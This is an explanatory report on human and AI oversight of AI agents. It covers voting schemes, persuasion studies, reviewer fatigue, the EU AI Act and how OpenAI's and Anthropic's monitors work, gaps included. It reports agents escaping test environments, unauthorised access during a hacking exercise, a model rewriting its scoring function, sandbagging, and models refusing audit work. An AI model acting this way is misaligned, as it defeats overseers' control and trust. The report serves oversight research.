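People who rate answers have no say in whether the city should use a purchasing agent at all, what data it learns from or what tests it must pass. Bachmann and colleagues argue that a small number of people usually make these choices, and that everyone they affect should have a share in them. They call this collective control of AI. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine conflicting preferences. They match each stage of development with a type of vote that the theory already covers:

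| Decision | What people would choose | Suggested kind of vote |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use | Tests the system must pass, and the pass marks | A vote for a set of tests; the median for each pass mark |
| Training data | The mix of data, and types to leave out | A rule that divides a whole into shares |
| Labels on the data | The right label when annotators disagree | A voting rule, or a spread of several labels |
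| Design and training settings | A balance between ability and, for instance, energy use | A vote among workable designs, or a power to veto some |
| Fine-tuning | The principles the model should follow | A vote for a set of principles |
| Behaviour in use | The mix of information sources, and principles for conflicts | Shares and principles agreed in advance |

They would also open up the choice of training objectives, and the final decision on whether the finished system has met its tests.

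The result depends a good deal on how the votes are combined. Suppose six of the nine panel members want the same three principles for the agent and the other three members want three different ones. If the panel takes the three principles with the most votes, the larger group gets all of them. A proportional rule would give the smaller group one. For numbers, Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians because they limit the effect of extreme or tactical answers. Suppose each member names the largest contract that the agent may sign alone, and the median is 500,000 dollars and the highest figure is 1 million. If the member who named 1 million changes it to 100 million, the median stays the same, but the average rises by 11 million.

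Their second proposal is a way to test a finished system. They write an AI system as a function

$$f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n) = Y,$$

where $X$ is a request, $P_1$ to $P_n$ are the stated preferences of $n$ people or groups, and $Y$ is the output. For a given request, the system works like a voting rule that picks one output from all the possible ones. A request for road salt might come with preferences from the finance office, the roads department and residents' groups, and the output would be the order. Many current systems take no account of such preferences, which Bachmann and colleagues compare to an extreme form of dictatorship.

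Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. Bachmann and colleagues adapt several of them:

- Anonymity requires the system to treat everyone's preferences alike. A system that ignores everybody passes this test, and people whom a decision affects more may deserve more weight.
- Participation means that nobody gets a worse result by stating a preference. Some ordinary voting rules fail this, and an AI could fail it by using what people reveal to pursue its own objective.
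- Unanimity rules out an output if everyone prefers another available one.
- Pareto efficiency also rules out an output if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. An output that is ideal for one group and terrible for the rest can still pass.
- The majority criterion rules out an output if most people prefer another available one.

AI systems are too complex and variable for anyone to prove that they always satisfy such axioms, so the proposal is to count how often they fail. One check is to run a request twice, with and without people's preferences. The system fails if people prefer the result that ignored their preferences. Checking fairness over time requires a longer record of decisions. A group with 20 per cent of the weight should influence at least 20 per cent of them, and a suitable small supplier that never gets an order would have grounds for complaint.

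In this form, the majority criterion rules out every option when preferences run in a circle, as with the three bids, so even a perfectly fair system would fail it. A high failure count could mean that the system ignores people, or only that their preferences are circular.

Bachmann and colleagues do not test their theoretical account on a real system. They leave open who should have a say, how much weight each group should get, and how to ask people without technical training about technical choices. They want a democratic body, perhaps a council with expert advisers, to set the weights. They recognise that developers can cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion. Their model excludes the company that controls the system from the group of voters. The tests therefore measure how well a system responds to people's preferences, but the company can still change the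 system.

### When more voters help

So far the votes have been about what people want. Some questions also have a right answer, such as whether an invoice is genuine. For these, the Marquis de Condorcet gave a famous argument for large groups in 1785, now called the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that $n$ people, an odd number, vote between two answers. Each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

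$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

As the group grows, this probability rises towards one if $p$ is above one half and falls towards zero if $p$ is below one half.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

An AI that can lower each voter's accuracy from 60 to 40 per cent can therefore make a large electorate's majority vote almost always wrong instead of almost always right. Adding voters then makes a wrong result more likely.

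The theorem also assumes that people vote for the answer they believe is right and make their mistakes independently. Independence is hard to achieve when everyone relies on the same information. Suppose that one time in ten the purchasing agent gives all the voters a misleading report, which lowers each voter's accuracy to 40 per cent. With 101 voters, the majority is then right about 88 per cent of the time overall, and adding voters can never raise this above 90 per cent. Giving some voters a separate source of information would help more than adding voters. AI monitors that share a blind spot pose a similar problem.

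### How persuasive AI is

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

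The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Ordinary participants shifted opinions by 4.7 points relative to the comparison group, the canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. When 43 debaters returned after training against the AI that had beaten them, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

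Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages and delays, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

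*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, an AI had raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers found no remaining effect from either.

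None of this shows that AI lowers a voter's accuracy from 60 to 40 per cent. The participants gave opinions on policy, which have no agreed right answer, so a 13-point shift in agreement is not an equal loss of accuracy. An AI that argues for the truth could make voters more accurate. But the jury theorem shows that even a fairly small loss of accuracy could do damage. If persuasion did lower accuracy by 13 points, from 60 to 47 per cent, a majority of 101 voters would be right only about 27 per cent of the time. If only two points of that loss remained by the day of the vote, the majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

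A delay between the agent's case and the vote might therefore help, but the study doesn't show how long it should be, because the researchers measured nothing between the end of the conversation and the follow-up months later. There is better evidence for limiting how much the agent may write to the panel, although the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as an elite debater with coaching. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a panel that meets in person and knows the agent well could be easier or harder to persuade.

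### Trials of public input

An AI can also win votes by offering people something they prefer. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI at DeepMind to design a rule for sharing money. Groups of four people played an online investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, the players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule shared it out. One player usually started each round with more coins than the others. The AI learned its rule by trying to win the votes of simulated players, which the researchers had trained to imitate how real people played and voted.

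New groups then played one game under the AI's rule and another under a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a final paid round. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares and 61 per cent against returns in proportion to contributions. It won only 54.5 per cent against a rule that based returns on the share of their own coins people contributed, and the two were about equally popular under the most unequal starting conditions. Like that rule, the AI's rule took account of what each player could afford, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. In a separate test, players preferred the AI's rule to the decisions of trained human referees by 63 to 37 per cent.

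The vote was binding, but only on the players and only for the final round. The players voted after playing under both rules and seeing what they earned, so they were judging results instead of the AI's arguments. Most voters on AI policy will not have that advantage. A city could give the panel some of that experience by trying two purchasing rules for a month each before the panel chooses between them.

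In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic ran the project, using Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A sample of 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not satisfy, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity.

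To choose among the statements, the researchers first grouped participants who tended to vote alike, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with it. If the groups had 700 and 300 people, a statement supported by 90 per cent of the large group and 30 per cent of the small one would have 72 per cent support overall but score only $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. A statement with 65 per cent support in both groups would score 0.42, despite having less support overall. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed about 85 per cent support in each group if they agreed equally, and at least 72 per cent in one group even if the other agreed unanimously.

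*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The high cut-off partly addresses this, because neither group could impose a principle that most of the other rejected. But the method protects only minorities that show up as a group in the voting. If 5 per cent of participants have a disability and are spread across both groups, a statement might pass easily even if all of them opposed it.

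The researchers then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents were the same, but the public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Nobody directly measured how closely either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this for individual principles. The researchers also let the model settle conflicts between principles, which may be where votes matter most. The public's choices determined the constitution for one experimental model, but Anthropic used its own constitution for its Claude models at the time.

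For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific answers instead of rules. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

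The 80 per cent figure probably makes the document look somewhat better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which likely affected how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts. Researchers and a second AI process turned the disagreements into proposed changes, but nobody asked participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

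OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside. They did not simply follow the rankings because participants had judged each answer on its own, without weighing risks such as mass political persuasion. Changes to higher-priority rules in the document were also less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but participants in this trial only advised the company, which made the decisions.

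## How much people can review

Votes and rewards both depend on somebody having looked at what the AI did. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions an hour, or 200,000 actions in total. At 30 seconds a review, one person can check 120 actions an hour, so the company needs about 1,670 reviewers working at all times. Filling one post day and night takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so the company would have to employ about 7,000 reviewers. Even then, 30 seconds is only long enough to read a line in an order log, and nobody could find a bad clause in a ten-year waste contract in that time.

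The company could instead send people one action in a thousand and give them 20 minutes to understand each. That makes 200 cases an hour, enough work for about 67 reviewers at a time. The other 199,800 actions go ahead without human review, so how many harmful actions people see depends on who or what picks the 200. If the agents do harm as often as in the city's example, 20 times in 10,000 actions, then 400 of the hour's actions are harmful, and people see at most half of them even with a perfect choice.

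### Choosing which cases people see

A fixed threshold, such as the city's 500,000-dollar limit, is predictable and takes little effort to apply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes another threshold, used for the company's software-writing agent. The agent may read and search files freely, an AI monitor checks riskier actions, and a person steps in once the monitor has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But thresholds measure a stand-in for danger. The city's limit is based on price, so it would miss a 400-dollar order of the wrong chemical for the waterworks.

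Random samples have no such blind spot, but they rarely catch a bad act that happens only once. If people review 1 per cent of actions at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of seeing a one-off fraud, a 63 per cent chance of seeing something the agent does 100 times, and a 95 per cent chance if it does it 300 times. A good reason to keep a small random sample is that it also shows how often things go wrong among the cases that every other rule lets through.

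The AI can also ask when it is unsure, as in Schulman's leash. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful, $H$ the cost of the harm, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches it and $c$ the cost of the review. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,H > c.$$

If a review costs 20 dollars, a harmful action could lose 50,000 dollars and the reviewer catches every harmful action, the agent should ask for a review whenever it estimates the chance of harm at more than 0.04 per cent. This rule leaves the choice to the agent, which knows the most about the action, but it doesn't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

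A program can learn from people's past decisions which actions they would stop. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on AIs learning to play Atari games by trial and error. A person watched for about four hours and blocked every action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over. It prevented all of the simple catastrophes but only some of the more complex ones, partly because the game-playing AI found situations in which the imitation failed.

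The researchers concluded that the human labour would become infeasible in harder environments. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues called constant human readiness "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms". People must review more actions as harm becomes rarer, because the imitator needs examples of harm to learn from. At the city's rate of one harmful action in 500, just collecting 1,000 such examples for the training data would take 500,000 reviews, or about two years of one person's full-time work at 30 seconds each.

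### When an AI has reason to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) used game theory to work out when an agent would choose to ask for help. They start with a trained agent that nobody may alter. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and a control layer around it chooses to go ahead ("play") or ask. The person chooses to trust or oversee at the same moment, because in practice people cannot always be on hand to answer every question.

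| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The action goes ahead | The person may keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person cannot override an AI that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati set it up this way to see what would make an AI ask voluntarily.

Their main guarantee covers games in which the long-run value to each side splits into two parts:

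$$V_{AI} = \Phi + U_{AI}, \qquad V_H = \Phi + U_H.$$

The AI's and the person's payoffs both include $\Phi$, called the potential. The AI's other term, $U_{AI}$, depends only on how the person behaves, so any gain the AI gets by playing instead of asking must come through $\Phi$, and the person receives it too. The AI's choices can affect the person's other term, $U_H$. The proof assumes that $U_H$ doesn't fall when the AI asks less often, so the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under that assumption, an AI that gains by playing instead of asking cannot make the person worse off. The assumption would fail for a purchasing officer who stays in practice by answering the agent's questions.

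Designers can meet both conditions by giving the two sides the same reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and for checking. If some safe way of working together exists, the safe arrangement with the least oversight is stable, because neither side can reduce oversight further on its own without allowing an unsafe action. But the designers have to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and a city that could do that for every purchase would have much less need for oversight.

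In one test, an agent had learned the quickest route across a grid before the researchers put lava on it in three places. A program played the person. It could recognise lava but didn't know a good way round it, so it replaced dangerous steps with random safe ones. During training, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero. Asking and checking fell from about half of all steps to 28 per cent.

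A more realistic test used 144 tasks, such as giving house guests access to a smart lock. Two copies of a language model learned the two roles. After training, the AI asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, while its partner checked 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. No human took part, and the researchers built the tasks so that a check always made a risky step safe. Checking even 2.7 per cent of the company's 200,000 hourly actions for 20 minutes each would take 1,800 people, more than the company needed to skim everything.

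Overman and Bayati intend the game for AIs that cooperate, where the danger is that people trust the AI too readily or cannot keep up with it. An AI that wanted to avoid a check could choose to play, which means acting without asking a person first.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

A later method takes this choice away from the agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have the agent propose several actions and score each for usefulness, $U(a)$. One option must always be a cautious baseline, $a_0$, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, then scores every option. The penalty for an option adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the baseline:

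$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

The system picks the option with the highest $U(a) - \lambda\Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. Suppose signing a contract at once has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5, while asking the purchasing officer is the baseline, with a usefulness of 0.4. The system signs if $\lambda$ is below 1 and asks otherwise.

Nobody has to guess the right $\lambda$ in advance. After each action the system learns how much harm it did, as a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts:

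$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, so the long-run rate of harm settles at no more than one in 20.

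Overman and Bayati prove that after $T$ actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting level of caution and $\bar\lambda$ is a level at which the agent always takes the baseline. If these are 0 and 3, the second term allows 11 extra percentage points of harm after 100 actions and about one after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

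It does need a baseline that never causes harm, and overseers whose scores together distinguish every other option from that baseline. Somebody also has to observe the harm after each action. If they observe it up to $D$ actions late, the bound loosens by $D/T$. For the purchasing agent, if a clause costs the city money in year six, nobody would observe the harm until about three million actions later, and until then the bound would be too loose to guarantee anything.

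The researchers tested the method on 300 real software faults. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs with different amounts of effort, and the most thorough one had a 50 per cent chance of carrying instructions to plant a security flaw. Ten overseers running on a smaller model each saw the repair and four random files from the project. The least thorough repair was the baseline.

| Setting | Repairs chosen with a planted flaw | Faults actually fixed |
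|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker models restrained the stronger one, but at the 5 per cent target the system gave up about half of the repairs it could have made. The close match between target and result also depended on perfect feedback. The researchers knew which repairs had a flaw and could tell the system after every choice, which a city usually cannot do.

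The method controls the rate of harmful actions, so a 1 per cent target would still let the purchasing agent take 100 of them a week. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. A long harmless spell lowers $\lambda$, so the first disaster might come when the system is most permissive.

### What happens to the reviewers

In both models, a case is safe once it reaches a careful overseer or a safe default. Real reviewers are less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take a single action. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is little evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment, telling them that they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through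 each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it.

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Some of that fall may reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. An AI monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the monitor allowed, so together they would have caught 89.6 per cent.

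Anthropic ran this study to support replacing the requests with its own monitor, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. Even so, a detection rate near 13.6 per cent would raise the threshold for asking in the earlier formula from a 0.04 to about a 0.29 per cent chance of harm, because reviewers would miss most harmful actions. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off all requests or told the agent not to ask again about running commands.

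Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" to mean that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among several ways that supervising an AI makes people worse at supervising it. This position paper has no new measurements, but it draws on decades of research into automation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55 per cent of the time, although the information they needed was available to check. People are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues report from a 2026 study that software developers who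 supervise agents take similar shortcuts. The developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Loss of skill takes longer to show. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics or their patients could explain part of the drop.

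Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they haven't measured one. If developers train agents on approvals from tired reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers would then have even less information to judge the agents' work.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the article as requiring that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, interpret results correctly, and reject those results or shut the system down. Article 26 requires the organisation using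 the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, two people must verify a biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whereas the European Commission had first proposed waiting until technical standards were available.

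A person's mere presence does not satisfy the law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites draft Commission guidelines under which a high-risk system stays in that class if the reviewer added to it cannot in fact overturn its output. The testers who approved the dangerous command could have rejected it, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so the law leaves open how often reviewers must catch such commands for oversight to count as effective. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight planned ahead of an agent's actions can meet the requirement if the overseers can inspect the system and interpret its output.

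### Better questions, practice and rest

The way developers ask for approval may be part of the problem. Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent of requests for single actions, but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. People may have more to say about a whole piece of work than about one command within it. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, though, since the user may have wanted something else.

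Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing related actions together and having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. The purchasing officer might rank three bids before learning which one the agent prefers. They cite a 2021 experiment with 199 people, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared designs that made people stop and think with designs that only added an explanation to the AI's advice. Making people stop and think reduced overreliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the most effective designs. Explanations alone help less, because they can be wrong and people seldom study them closely.

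Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake threats to X-ray scans. A city could likewise plant a few bad invoices, count how many its reviewers catch, and give them a break or more training when they catch fewer. Breaks and shorter shifts alone are unlikely to be enough, because in Anthropic's test even testers who were early in their sessions approved the dangerous command about five times in six. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine such measures and to bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing it. They leave it to others to test how well the combination works.

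Keeping reviewers skilled also takes time away from reviewing. *The oversight paradox* recommends that employers schedule time for people who work with AI to practice without it, as pilots practice without autopilot. If the company's reviewers spent one day in five doing the agents' work themselves, it would need 84 reviewers instead of 67.

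## How AI monitors work and how often they are right

In Anthropic's test, an AI monitor blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that most human testers approved. Each of those commands was clearly dangerous on its own, but many harmful acts look ordinary individually, like the purchasing agent's three orders of 49,000 dollars. A monitor may have to read hours of work to recognise them. Reading everything that carefully would cost too much, so companies build monitors in stages, with the cheapest check first.

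### One case in OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI described its staged monitor in a post on 29 October 2026. The company had expanded the system after July, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No misbehaviour monitor was running on those tests. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI describes the stages in detail in *OpenAI* (2026).

Suppose an agent taking a programming test connects to an outside server, although the test environment is supposed to have no internet access. Activation probes check the case first. As a model works, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany misbehaviour. *Rogue AI Agents* calls this white-box monitoring because it looks inside the model, whereas black-box monitoring covers only what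 the model writes and does.

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes a lot of false alarms. It is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the later stages a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes did not flag. If the probes missed the agent's connection, the case would still have a one in twenty chance of being passed on. If the later stages confirm five bad cases in the sample, the unflagged traffic as a whole probably contains about 100.

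Next, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its use of tools. The reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. For training runs of the most advanced models, and for employees' use of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, monitoring starts at this stage, without the probes. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing both at least every 30 minutes.

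The reviewer might notice the outside connection but not be able to tell whether the test allowed it. An investigating agent then reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's entire history, look up the purpose of the test and run code in an isolated environment. It might find that the instructions permitted a download from that server, or that the monitored agent had tried several other servers first. OpenAI uses one investigator to look for incidents that somebody needs to stop and another to look for behaviour that researchers should study.

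For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether to alert a person. The logs can show whether a connection succeeded and how much data went through it, even if the agent's own account leaves this out.

The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. There are too many false alarms to page people at all hours about everything, so only alerts from the training of the most advanced models can wake somebody at night. Other alerts go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. An alert about the agent's programming test on a Friday evening might wait until Monday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

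For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the system covers every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also covers most work by somewhat weaker models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

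Customers' agents get less human review. A version of the system monitors tool use by models that exceed OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation and alert a business customer, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. It may also have less context when OpenAI has promised not to keep any of a customer's data.

### What OpenAI's monitor has caught

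To see what difference the expansion made, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with its new monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. No outsider has published a check of this replay. OpenAI also knew the July incident in detail when it expanded the monitors, so the result is weak evidence about how quickly the monitors would find a new kind of attack.

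In a real case in September, a model reached the internet during a training run from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. This case shows that the system can work in time, but one success is weak evidence about the detection rate, because OpenAI can only report the cases it knows about.

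OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Its October post did not give detection rates, but it reported that monitors built on the model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier monitor had performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real use. Measuring that would require another way of finding the missed cases.

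Outside reviewers estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the relevant internal traffic was eligible for monitoring under the version that OpenAI ran before the expansion, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. However accurate a monitor is, it misses harmful cases in traffic it doesn't check. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of the harmful cases in the traffic it checks, but checks only 75 per cent of the traffic, it catches 60 per cent of the harmful cases overall, assuming harm is equally common in the rest.

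### Reviewing the record afterwards

Anthropic also has AI monitors that read agents' work after it is done, which it calls offline monitoring. A commentary on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes two offline monitors that sample internal traffic at various rates. One monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.6, checks every output with extended reasoning from common agent set-ups, but it sees only the output. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal work by its advanced agents.

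Offline review is oversight rather than control, in Manheim and Homewood's terms. Neither it nor OpenAI's internal monitor delays each action, but the monitor's alerts, which come within 15 minutes, can arrive while the agent is still working. Offline review may take much longer to find a problem.

In September, Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a hacking exercise. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them by July. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, about seven months later, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

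Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and identified the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the wider search worked. The search could still have missed an incident if the scan found no sign of internet access or if Claude misjudged the transcript.

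An advantage of offline review is that a company can run a better monitor over old records. The wider search did this for work that had finished months earlier, too late to prevent any harm.

### Testing monitors on labelled cases

Measuring a detection rate requires cases where people already know what the agent did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a collection of such cases called MALT, made up of records of AI agents working on METR's test tasks. Human reviewers labelled some of the records for misbehaviour, and in October 2025 METR tested how well AI auditors could identify the same cases.

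A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, partly in response to METR's investigation of the July incident, which had relied heavily on AI analysts. They used two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They changed METR's original instructions to the auditors as little as possible so that the results would be comparable.

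The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. The plan appeared in its chain of thought, and every auditor flagged the case.

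The sandbagging figure needs more caution because most of those cases were staged. Someone had instructed a model to sabotage a task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that underperformed without being told to might leave different traces, so monitors could catch it more or less often than 80 per cent of the time.

Hall and Thompson also tried two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the records. They suspected that different instructions would have solved this. Still, a company that upgrades its monitor to a newer model has to check that the new model will review the records it is given.

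The false-positive rate depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses. Many monitors give each session a suspicion score and flag every session that scores above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless sessions. Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly every serious case, but were very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

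### Why most alarms are false

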